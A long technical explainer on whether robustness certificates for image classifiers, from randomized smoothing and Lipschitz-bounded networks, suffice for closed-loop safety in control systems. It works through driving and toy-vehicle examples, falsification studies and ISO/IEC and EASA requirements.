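# Which robustness guarantees a learned component's predictions need for closed-loop safety

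## A classifier inside a control loop, and what a robustness certificate says about it

In a control system, a sensor measures a physical process, a controller computes an action from the measurement, and the action changes the process, which the sensor then measures again. Some systems use a trained model, called a learned component, between the sensor and the controller because hand-written rules interpret camera images and laser scans poorly. For example, a driving system may use an image classifier to recognise snow on the road and then drive more slowly.

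It is well documented that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a classifier gives it. Machine-learning researchers have responded with robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change below a stated size alters the label of a given image. Such a certificate covers only the classifier. Whether a car that uses the classifier stays on the road also depends on the controller, the tyres and the surface, so it is not obvious how much a designer has to prove about the classifier to show that the whole system is safe. Control theory and machine learning also use the words "safe", "stable" and "robust" in different senses.

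### The loop

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving system of this kind. The plant, meaning the physical process being controlled, is a car on an asphalt road, and the sensor is a camera. A learned classifier labels each image as sunny, light rain, heavy rain or snow, and a fixed table converts the label into a range of cornering stiffness. Cornering stiffness is the sideways force a tyre produces per radian of slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels.

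| Label | Cornering stiffness (newtons per radian) |
|---|---|
| Sunny | 80,000–120,000 |
| Light rain | 60,000–80,000 |
| Heavy rain | 40,000–60,000 |
| Snow | 20,000–40,000 |

A slip angle of 0.02 radians (a little over one degree) gives a sideways force of 1,600 to 2,400 newtons in the sunny range and 400 to 800 newtons in the snow range. A car that steers on snow as if the road were sunny therefore gets between a sixth and a half of the force its controller allowed for.

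The controller uses the stiffness range to set the speed and the steering angle. It chooses the highest speed that keeps the tracking error and the strength of the control response within limits, and the limit on tracking error has to hold across the uncertainty that the range implies. A speed of zero always satisfies these limits, so the calculation always has a solution. The steering angle combines ordinary feedback with an adaptive term that estimates and cancels the effect of an error in the assumed stiffness. Yang and colleagues show that this controller keeps the car close to its intended path if the true stiffness lies inside the range, which depends on the classifier.

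Let the car's state s(t) at time t consist of its distance from the lane centre, its heading error, and the rates at which these two change. The camera produces an image x(t), the classifier f returns the label f(x(t)), the controller computes an action u(t) from the state and the label, and the car moves to the state s(t+1), where the camera takes the next image. A disturbance δ(t) to the image changes the classifier's input from the clean input x(t) to x(t) + δ(t), and it affects the car's motion only through the label.

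### Safety and stability

In control theory, safety is a property of the path that the state follows. The designer specifies a set of acceptable states, here all those with the car inside its lane, and the system is safe if the state never leaves that set. Designers usually establish safety through forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if every path that starts in the set stays in it. The full set of acceptable states rarely has this property. For example, no steering can keep a car in its lane if it is already at the very edge and heading outward. Designers therefore look for a smaller set, inside the acceptable one, that is forward invariant under their controller, and make sure the system starts in it.

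A target state is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance ε > 0, there is a distance r > 0 such that every path that starts within r of the target stays within ε of it forever. For the car, as Yang and colleagues put it informally, a path that starts near the lane centre stays near it. Many applications also require the state to return to the target in the long run, which control engineers call asymptotic stability.

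A system can be safe without being stable about its target. Suppose that the lane extends 1.5 metres to either side of the centre and that the car's offset s, in metres, changes at the rate s − s³ metres per second. At s = 1.5 the rate is 1.5 − 3.375 = −1.875, so the car moves back towards the centre, and at s = −1.5 it moves back equally fast. The car can therefore never leave the lane. At s = 0 it does not move, but at an offset of one centimetre the rate is slightly positive, so the car drifts outward and settles one metre from the centre. The same happens from any smaller offset other than zero, on either side. A lane-departure system that intervenes only near the markings might behave roughly like this.

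Stability does not guarantee safety either. Even if every path that starts close enough to the centre of the lane stays close, a car that starts a metre off centre and swings out to two metres before it settles has left the lane. The guarantee in Yang and colleagues is closer to stability than to safety. They call a controller robust if one constant bounds the distance between the actual and ideal states at all times, another bounds the distance between the actual and ideal actions, and the actual behaviour converges to that of a reference system. To keep the car in its lane, the first constant would also have to be smaller than the distance between the ideal path and the lane markings, but the definition sets no limit on its size.

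A standard tool for enforcing forward invariance is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller may take only actions for which dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0, so h can fall no faster than a set multiple of its current value. Far from the boundary, h is large and the condition rules out little. On the boundary, h cannot decrease any further, so the state cannot cross. Suppose that h = 2.25 − s² for the lane above, α is 1 per second, and the controller sets the sideways speed directly. The condition then allows an outward speed of up to 2 metres per second at an offset of 0.5 metres, about 0.1 at 1.4 metres, and none at 1.5 metres. In a real car, steering changes the sideways acceleration first and the position only later, so h must also depend on the sideways speed. Calculating dh/dt then requires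 a model of how the car responds to steering, and that response depends on the stiffness of the tyres. If the classifier labels a snowy road sunny, the controller can calculate that an action meets the condition when it actually violates it.

### Adversarial perturbations and prediction invariance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that changes the classifier's output, so that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Researchers measure its size by a norm. The ℓ2 norm, the most common choice in what follows, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

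The mathematics of adversarial robustness does not assume an attacker. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, treats adversarial perturbations as the worst case of ordinary noise. Random noise rarely produces them unless it is large, but a guarantee against the worst case also covers dirt on the lens or sensor noise, provided that their effect on the image stays below the bound.

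Road classifiers, like other classifiers, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Yang and colleagues' classifier was right 98.6% of the time on images from Carla, a driving simulator. Its accuracy fell to zero under a standard attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the error. On two sets of real driving images, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 80% for road surfaces and from 95.6% to 69% for weather.

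Most certificates address this weakness by proving prediction invariance, also called local or pointwise robustness. A classifier f has this property at an input x, for a perturbation size ε, if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of norm at most ε. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) state the condition in this form in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* before relaxing it. A certified radius is any ε for which the condition has been proved. It is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently, and it can be much smaller than that distance.

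Early work called this property safety. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines a classification decision as safe for a given image and a surrounding region if no permitted manipulation within the region changes the class. The user supplies the region and the manipulations, which may represent scratches or a change of camera angle, and the method assumes that a person would give every image in the region the same label. Huang and colleagues had self-driving cars in mind, including designs in which a classifier's output feeds a controller, and they held that the safety of a decision reduces in all such cases to the correct behaviour of the learned component. This is a strong claim in control theory, because their definition covers a label at one moment, while forward invariance concerns the path of a physical state over time.

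### Randomized smoothing

Proving prediction invariance exactly is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, so the computation can become impractical as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier g that is easier to reason about. For each image, g returns the label that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

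Suppose that a camera image shows heavy rain and that σ is 0.5. Over the noisy copies, let f return heavy rain with probability 0.90, snow with 0.07, light rain with 0.02 and sunny with 0.01. The smoothed label is heavy rain. Write p_A for the probability of the most frequent label and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

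R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution; it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Here Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.07) is −1.48, so R = 0.25 × 2.76 = 0.69.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the known probabilities. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The probability of heavy rain falls fastest if the region of images that f labels heavy rain has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the probability of snow rises fastest if its region lies on the far side of a second flat boundary, parallel to the first. A shift of length d then lowers the first probability to Φ(1.28 − d/σ) and raises the second to Φ(−1.48 + d/σ). The two meet, at about 0.46 each, when d/σ is 1.38, which again gives d = 0.69. So no classifier with the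 same probabilities can change its label under a shorter shift. The bound is tight, because for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with these probabilities would change its label. A larger certificate therefore requires more information about f than these probabilities provide.

In the formula, R grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image, so p_A falls and the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes on clean inputs. Cohen and colleagues train the original classifier on noisy images to reduce this loss of accuracy, since a network trained only on clean images can't be expected to label noisy ones correctly.

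Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the practical procedure estimates them by sampling, which requires many runs of f. It first runs f on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, to guess the most frequent label. It then draws a new batch of 100,000 copies and counts how often that label appears. If heavy rain appears 90,000 times, a standard confidence bound puts p_A at 0.897 or higher, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. The simplest upper bound on p_B is all the remaining probability, 0.103. The formula then reduces to σΦ⁻¹(0.897), or 0.63, slightly less than the 0.69 that the exact probabilities would give.

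When the evidence is too weak, the procedure abstains and returns no label or radius. The simple version does this whenever the lower bound on p_A is one half or less. For example, an image on the border between two conditions might have probability 0.48 for heavy rain, 0.30 for snow, 0.15 for light rain and 0.07 for sunny. The full formula gives a radius of about 0.12 before any allowance for sampling error, but the simple version abstains. Xin and colleagues also use a second method, which bounds the probabilities of the top label and its competitors separately and divides the permitted chance of error among these bounds. With enough samples, it can certify an image like this one.

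A car needs far fewer samples if it computes only the smoothed label and not the radius. The procedure then compares the counts of the two leading labels and abstains if chance could explain the difference. In an ImageNet experiment with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They also point out that an attacker can force abstention, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the two leading labels almost to a tie. The smoothed label stays the same, but a finite sample can no longer identify it. A benchmark counts an abstention as a miss, but a moving car still has to do something, so the designer must supply a fallback, such as slowing down. Safety then also depends on how that fallback affects the traffic around the car.

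### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

A second family of methods gives certificates without sampling. Before it picks a label, a classifier computes a score for each class. The score function F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of scores by more than L × d. If the ℓ2 norm measures both distances, the label cannot change within a radius of

(top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

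With L = 1 and top two scores of 3.1 and 2.4, the certified radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes one ordinary evaluation of the network, and the result is deterministic. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, bases its robustness radius on the same margin between scores and covers general p-norms.

Ordinary training leaves L unknown, and simple estimates of it are usually far too large to be useful, so a wide margin between scores is little evidence of robustness. For one image, Brau and colleagues compare a standard 56-layer network, whose margin of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, with a Lipschitz-bounded network that certifies a radius of about 0.24. Lipschitz-bounded networks restrict each layer so that it cannot amplify differences in its input. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the constant of the whole network, so L is at most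 1. Training must then increase the margins, because a tiny margin gives a valid certificate but only for a radius too small to be useful.

Both families derive their certificates from a Lipschitz bound. For a smoothed classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) for any label changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, regardless of the original network. The gap between the two leading labels therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the smoothing radius R. Smoothing gets its Lipschitz constant from the noise, but requires sampling and has a small chance of error, while a Lipschitz-bounded network gets its constant from restrictions on the architecture.

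"Deterministic" describes the theorem, but the software that implements it can still contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally checked one published certifier and found exploitable flaws in its code. In one of their demonstrations, the certifier labeled 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. One general source of error is that a common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

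### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. These results are dated, but they show how quickly certified accuracy can fall as the radius grows.

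Lipschitz-bounded networks have since grown to between one and two billion parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this size on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. More training data also helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, in which each doubling of the training set added only about 5% of certified accuracy. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They put the best empirical robustness on CIFAR-10, which is measured against known attacks and not proven, at 74%.

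Some reported certified accuracies for smoothing are much higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison had 69.8% and 29.2%. These radii are in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. An ℓ1 ball is much smaller than an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so these figures are not comparable with the ImageNet figures above or with other ℓ2 results. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear model of the network. A bound on that model holds for the network only if the calculation accounts for the difference between them.

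None of these benchmarks involves roads. The closest evidence for the running example comes from Yang and colleagues, who certified that labels on the simulated driving images would not change within radii of 0.61, 1.19 and 2.26 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. Classifying a handful of weather conditions is easier than classifying a thousand kinds of object, so the radii are large for the amount of noise. These figures are radii rather than certified accuracies, so they don't show what share of frames a given radius would cover.

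### What a certificate covers and what it leaves out

A certificate from randomized smoothing applies to one image, so each new camera frame needs its own. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier at a particular noise level, so it does not protect a controller that acts on the original network's label.

The choice of norm seriously limits what the certificate covers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Brightening every value by one step out of 255 is invisible to a person, but the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 1.5, more than twice the radius of 0.69 in the heavy-rain example. A slight change of exposure therefore falls outside the certificate. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on certified robustness and model security, gives the general rule that, in d dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees protection against changes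 to every pixel value only up to r/√d per value. The paper adds that certificates based on such norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the image, which are common for a camera on a vibrating car.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that, even within its norm, a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. Researchers often describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which presupposes that the original image is clean and its label correct. But an image that an attacker has already altered can also carry a certificate. Brau and colleagues make the same point: a certificate shows that the prediction at an input x is stable, meaning it does not change nearby, and a network that is confidently wrong at x remains confidently wrong throughout the certified region. Certified accuracy does account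 for correctness, but only on test images with recorded true labels, and a car on the road has no recorded label for its current frame.

The certificate is still informative if the designer knows a bound on the size of the attacker's perturbation. Suppose that the car receives an image, labels it sunny and computes a certified radius of 0.69 around it. If no perturbation can exceed 0.5, the clean image lies inside the certified region, so the smoothed classifier would have labelled it sunny too. Without that bound, this inference fails, because a larger perturbation could have moved an image of snow far into the region that the classifier labels sunny, where the certified radius may be just as large. The bound has to come from outside the certificate, for instance from an analysis of who can reach the camera and how.

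Cullen and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that certificates may at present be "security theater" and may even help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out places to search. Certificates can help attackers this way only if outsiders can read the radii, so the paper advises restricting access to them. The "security theater" criticism concerns how people present and interpret certificates, and the theorems still hold. Cullen and colleagues also concede that any improvement from a certificate still enhances security.

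One of their examples shows that a classifier can be invariant without distinguishing between inputs. It returns the same class for every input with a constant probability of 0.75, so it has a certificate everywhere, with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. A road classifier built this way that always returned "sunny" would have a valid certificate for every frame of a drive through snow.

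## Whether an unchanging prediction is necessary or sufficient for safety

A drive can be unsafe even if every frame has a valid certificate. Yang and colleagues argue that a drive can also be safe when small perturbations change the label. They call invariance "often too strict" because other predictions may have little effect on safety or stability. They note that research on adversarial attacks commonly treats all errors as equally bad. In a control loop, some errors destabilise the system while others hardly affect it, and a numerically small error can still cause a serious safety violation.

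### The argument that safety does not require invariance

If a prediction affects the plant only through the action it causes, and some wrong labels cause safe actions, then a perturbation can change the label without endangering the system.

The claim about actions follows from the structure of the loop only if "action" covers everything that depends on the prediction. A controller may use the classifier's scores as well as its label, and a perturbation can change the scores without changing the label. A controller may also remember earlier labels. If it acts on the most frequent of the last ten labels, a wrong label can affect the current action and the next nine, so the designer has to compare sequences of actions. Sometimes a person carries out part of the response. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017)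 describes an automatic emergency brake that first warns the driver and intervenes only if the driver does not brake.

A correct label can still lead to the wrong action if it arrives late. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, describes a common policy for missed deadlines, which is to repeat the last action or set the action to zero. The paper's argument about deadlines closely resembles the one about labels. Engineers have traditionally required every control task to finish on time, but a late result may be harmless in steady driving and dangerous in a sharp manoeuvre. A weaker rule, that at least m of any k consecutive results arrive on time, can be enough if the state stays within a set distance of its ideal path.

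Whether a wrong label leads to a safe action depends on the controller and the state of the system. Yang and colleagues consider it safe for the classifier to label a sunny road rainy, because the controller only becomes more conservative. Their theorem does not establish this, because it requires the true stiffness to lie in the range that the predicted label selects. A dry road with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per radian lies outside the range for either kind of rain. The car would drive more slowly, but a controller that underestimates the stiffness also tends to steer too hard. For example, a controller that assumes a stiffness of 50,000 would use a slip angle of 0.02 radians to produce a sideways force of 1,000 newtons, but on the dry road that angle produces 2,000 newtons. Establishing safety would require showing that the lower speed and the adaptive term compensate for this.

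### A vehicle with five positions

Checking every label is possible in a simple enough system. Suppose a vehicle moves along a line in whole steps. Positions −2 to 2 are acceptable, and the vehicle crashes at −3 or 3. A classifier uses a camera image to label the vehicle's position left, centre or right. The controller moves the vehicle by +1 if the label is "left" and by −1 if it is "right", and keeps it still if the label is "centre". The correct label is left at −2 and −1, centre at 0, and right at 1 and 2.

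Without any disturbance, a vehicle at position p that takes step a moves to p + a, so a label is safe if p + a lies between −2 and 2. If wind also pushes the vehicle by d after each action, where d is −1, 0 or 1, the next position is p + a + d, and a label is safe only if p + a lies between −1 and 1.

| Position | Correct label | Safe labels without wind | Safe labels with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
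| −2 | left | left, centre | left |
| −1 | left | left, centre, right | left, centre |
| 0 | centre | left, centre, right | left, centre, right |
| 1 | right | left, centre, right | centre, right |
| 2 | right | centre, right | right |

Without wind, only two of the fifteen combinations of position and label cause a crash: "right" at −2 and "left" at 2. Every safe label leads to one of the five positions, and each position has a safe label, so the vehicle never crashes as long as every label is safe. An attacker who could choose among the safe labels could move the vehicle from 0 to 2 and hold it there, but could not make it crash. At −1, 0 and 1, the attacker could choose any label. In this example, safety therefore does not require the prediction to stay unchanged.

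With wind, six of the fifteen combinations can cause a crash, and at positions −2 and 2 only the correct label is safe. At these two positions the classifier must return the correct label for every perturbed image, which for a correct classifier is the same as prediction invariance. Safety can therefore require invariance in some states of a system but not in others.

If the wind can push the vehicle by two steps, p + a must be 0. No label achieves this at −2 or 2, and the wind can carry the vehicle there from any other position, so even a perfect classifier cannot prevent a crash. Safety would require a controller that can take two steps at a time and a classifier that can distinguish position 1 from position 2.

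A classifier that always answers "centre" has an unlimited certified radius. Without wind, the vehicle never moves, so it is safe and Lyapunov stable about the centre, but a vehicle that starts at 2 stays one step from a crash. With wind, three pushes in the same direction carry the vehicle from 0 to a crash at 3. A classifier that picks at random from the last column of the table has no invariance at −1, 0 or 1, yet it never causes a crash.

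The table lists labels by true position. A designer can check the classifier against the table in advance, using images taken at known positions, but the vehicle cannot look up its own row while moving because it needs the classifier to determine its position.

### Finding the states where errors matter

Real systems have too many states and images to list in a table. Dreossi and colleagues developed a way to search them called compositional falsification. Falsification means looking for a run of the system that violates a specification. The method is compositional because it analyses the classifier and the rest of the system separately. Searching images and driving conditions together would be infeasible, because there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

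The method simulates the system twice, once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong, and records the starting conditions from which the system stays safe each time. If a starting condition is unsafe even with perfect labels, a better classifier can't help. If it is safe with both classifiers, errors there are unlikely to matter. The conditions that are safe with perfect labels and unsafe with wrong ones form the region of uncertainty. The method searches only this region for images that the real classifier gets wrong, then simulates the full system with those images to see whether the specification fails.

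Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle. The car's radar measured distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the brake relied on the image classifier AlexNet to detect obstacles. The specification required the distance to the vehicle to stay above zero. Each run was scored on how well it met this specification. The score is in effect the smallest distance in metres during the run, so a negative score means a collision. The classifier often missed a vehicle in the middle of the road in dim light.

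| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | no collision |

Dreossi and colleagues call the misclassifications in the last three runs "benign". The region of uncertainty is based on an error in every frame, so a car whose classifier makes fewer errors can still avoid a collision inside it. The outcomes don't follow a simple rule, since the car avoided a collision from 35 metres at 24 miles per hour but not from 40 metres at 25. When the researchers moved the pictured vehicle to the side of the road, where the classifier could recognise it, the run from 45 metres at 27 miles per hour ended with a score of 9.09 instead of a collision.

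In their clearest example of a harmless error, a second classifier, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a vehicle 4.88 metres away, a distance at which the brake uses only the radar. The car collided at any initial speed from 4 to 40 miles per hour, but it would have done so even with a perfect classifier. In another simulator, the brake depended on a classifier that detected cows on the road with 95% accuracy on validation images, and most of the misclassified images that the researchers tried led to a collision. A system with a second sensor can tolerate errors that are dangerous in a system without one.

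Comparing two imaginary classifiers is a good way to find failures, but it does not prove that there are none. With more than two labels, a classifier can be wrong in several ways. At position 2 in the windless example, the wrong label "centre" is harmless but "left" causes a crash. A classifier that is wrong only some of the time can also be worse than one that is always wrong. Suppose a car changes lanes when its classifier reports that the next lane is clear. If the lane is clear, the car completes the manoeuvre when the classifier is always right and stays where it is when the classifier is always wrong, but it may end up straddling the line if the classifier alternates. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their framework could also support proofs of safety. Such a proof would have to allow for any label at any moment, as the five-position table does.

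### Why invariance is not sufficient

Suppose that no perturbation is larger than ε and that every frame has a certified radius of at least ε. The system is then safe if the classifier labels clean images correctly in every state the system can reach, and if the controller keeps the system safe when the labels are correct. The classifier that always answers "centre" fails the first condition, and a wind of two steps makes the controller fail the second. In both cases the vehicle crashes even though the certificates remain valid.

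Guaranteeing the radius in every frame is also hard, because a moving vehicle keeps producing new images. In *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control With Safety In Mind*, Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu point out that most robustness research shows that the output stays the same under small enough perturbations, whereas in a closed loop the measurement can change a lot and the label switches over time. They also warn that a low error rate on test images does not by itself make control safe. The usual interpretation of an error rate assumes that inputs are independent, but in a loop each prediction influences which images come next. In the braking experiment, AlexNet failed when the vehicle ahead was in the middle of the road. Moving a vehicle across the road changes every pixel it covers or uncovers, which is usually a much larger change than a certificate allows.

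For any classifier with more than one label, some images have a certified radius close to zero. If the label is left when the vehicle is at −2 and centre when it is at 0, the label must change at some position b in between. When the clean image changes continuously with the vehicle's position, images from just before and just after b are almost identical but have different labels. The certified radius can't exceed the distance to the nearest image with a different label, so it shrinks to zero as the vehicle approaches b. For example, if moving by a centimetre changes the image by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, no image taken within 1.3 centimetres of b can have a certified radius of 0.69.

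A fast vehicle might cross such a narrow strip between two frames, but other conditions change more slowly. If rain turns to snow over ten minutes, a camera recording thirty frames per second takes 18,000 images of the transition, and many of them may lie near the boundary between the two labels. Better training can move the boundary but can't remove it unless the classifier becomes constant, and a constant classifier gives the controller no information about when to change its action.

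Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give every image in a region the same label. This assumption fails here because, near b, a person would also label some of the images "left" and others "centre".

A designer who requires a certificate in every frame therefore needs a fallback at the boundary, and stopping is not always a good one. If the vehicle stops at b, the scene in front of the camera no longer changes, so the certificate keeps failing and the vehicle stays there.

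### What safety requires near a decision boundary

Near a boundary, the classifier may return either of two labels, so both labels have to be safe there. Consider the windy example again, with continuous positions and a crash anywhere outside the range from −2 to 2. A label is safe if p + a lies between −1 and 1, which gives the following ranges:

| Label | Step | Positions where the label is safe |
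|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | −2 to 0 |
| Centre | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Right | −1 | 0 to 2 |

Left and centre are both safe between −1 and 0. If the designer places the boundary between them at −0.5, the classifier can misjudge the position by up to half a step in either direction without causing a crash. A boundary at 0.5 between centre and right allows the same error.

If the designer removes the label "centre", the only position where both remaining labels are safe is exactly 0. At 0.1, the label "left" moves the vehicle to 1.1, and a full step of wind then carries it to 2.1. The classifier would have to locate the boundary perfectly, and a certificate would not help, because the certified radius at the boundary is zero for any classifier. Better training can't solve this problem, but giving the controller the option to stand still does.

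Poonawala and colleagues include this requirement in their model of the loop. They treat the boundary between two labels as a switching surface, a surface in the state space where the control law changes. A classifier trained on images will not reproduce the intended surface exactly, so they allow either label within a distance Δ of it on each side. In the five-position example, Δ could be up to 0.5.

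Within the strip, the model allows the state to move in the direction that either label causes or in any weighted average of the two. The averages are needed because each label may push the state towards the other label's side, so that the state switches rapidly back and forth and slides along the surface. Poonawala and colleagues define safety as forward invariance of a chosen set of states and require it for every motion the model allows. They use the model both to train classifiers and to analyse them.

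Allowing any sequence of labels in the strip also guards against instability from switching between two control laws, which can occur even when each law is stable on its own. Showing that the system would be safe if either label stayed constant is therefore not enough. The disadvantage of the strip is that it is conservative. Poonawala and colleagues acknowledge that their robust model may allow far too many motions, some of which violate the required property even though a less conservative model would satisfy it. The designer then fails to certify a system that is actually safe.

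### What standards ask of a learned component

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It uses "stability" to mean the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, which differs from the term's meaning in control theory. A classifier meets the stability criterion if a particular decision holds for every input in a given domain, which is a form of prediction invariance.

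ISO/IEC recommend this criterion for any decision-making process that a neural network handles, but they describe it as suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout. A domain that contains the transition from rain to snow does not fit this description. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that a local guarantee for one test image does not apply to another.

The ISO/IEC standard has one criterion for an unchanging prediction and a separate one, called reachability, for the safety of a closed loop. Reachability is whether a system that uses the network for control can reach a specified set of states, such as collisions between aircraft. To check it, an engineer needs a model of how each action affects the next state of the environment. If the environment is random, the result is a probability. Reachability can express safety properties that, in the standard's words, "go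 beyond input-output properties".

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA expects an applicant to verify that the trained model is stable across its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is designed for. The tests must cover edge cases and expected input fluctuations such as sensor noise. A separate objective covers robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, with additional tests on adversarial inputs and on inputs from outside the domain. The applicant then verifies stability and robustness again on the version of the model that will run on the target hardware.

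For the stability objective, EASA asks for verification cases and does not specify a radius, which seems to leave room for an applicant to show that label changes near a boundary are harmless. If the objective required an unchanging label everywhere in the domain, no classifier with more than one label could meet it. EASA considers formal methods promising for the robustness objective but notes that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It also wants the applicant to feed the model's measured performance back into the system's safety assessment.

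The concept paper is not definitive guidance. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to three months of public consultation and planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to the European Union's AI Act.

### The case for invariance

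Prediction invariance isn't always necessary for safety, but it ensures more than weaker guarantees do. If the controller uses only the label and a perturbation changes no label in any frame, every action and state stays the same, so the perturbed run is identical to the clean run under the same wind. It is just as comfortable, takes just as long, and returns the vehicle to the centre if the clean run did. A guarantee that every label is safe rules out only a crash. In the windless example, it would still allow an attacker to hold the vehicle at position 2 indefinitely.

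A certificate of invariance also needs no model of the plant, so a supplier can certify a classifier without knowing which car will use it. The supplier also does not have to define what snow looks like. Huang and colleagues observe that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, because ideally they should match human perception. An engineer can still prove that a label does not change.

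A certificate of invariance applies to any controller that uses the label, and it stays valid when the control software changes as long as the classifier remains the same. A car might use a single weather label to set its speed, following distance and headlights, and a wrong label that is harmless for one of these may be dangerous for another. With a weaker guarantee, the designer would need a list of safe labels for each use and would have to revise the lists whenever the control software changed.

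A mistake in a list of safe labels can't invalidate a certificate of invariance. Suppose the designer of the five-position vehicle prepares the table for a track without wind, then uses the vehicle on a windy one. The table allows "centre" at position 2, but with that label a single push from the wind makes the vehicle crash. A certificate that the label at position 2 remains "right" would hold with or without wind, and the vehicle would be safe in wind of up to one step.

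These advantages apply mainly to the analysis of the classifier. To conclude that the whole system is safe, someone still has to show that the controller works with correct labels, which requires a model of the plant. Invariance lets two teams do these analyses separately, with the correct label as the only link between them. This separation fails near decision boundaries, where no classifier can certify invariance. It also gives the designer no way to judge how serious a failed certificate is in a particular frame.

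A designer can also combine the two kinds of guarantee. For the original vehicle with five separate positions and wind of up to one step, the classifier's label must be correct and invariant for images taken at −2 and 2. At −1 and 1, ruling out one label is enough, and at 0 the classifier needs no certificate.

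## Safe sets of labels for each true class

The table for the five-position vehicle lists the safe labels at each position. Yang and colleagues make a similar list for their car, but organise it by true label. For each label l, the safe set S(l) contains the labels that lead the controller to act safely when the true label is l. The certificate then only has to show that a perturbation cannot move the smoothed classifier's label out of this set.

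| True label | Safe labels besides the correct one | Unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | light rain, heavy rain, snow | none |
| Light rain | heavy rain, snow | sunny |
| Heavy rain | snow | sunny, light rain |
| Snow | none | sunny, light rain, heavy rain |
| Asphalt | cobblestone, sand | none |
| Cobblestone | sand | asphalt |
| Sand | none | asphalt, cobblestone |

The upper four rows are for a weather classifier and the lower three for a road-surface classifier. For both, a label is safe if it stands for a road at least as slippery as the real one. Every weather label is therefore safe on a dry road, while only the correct label is safe on snow.

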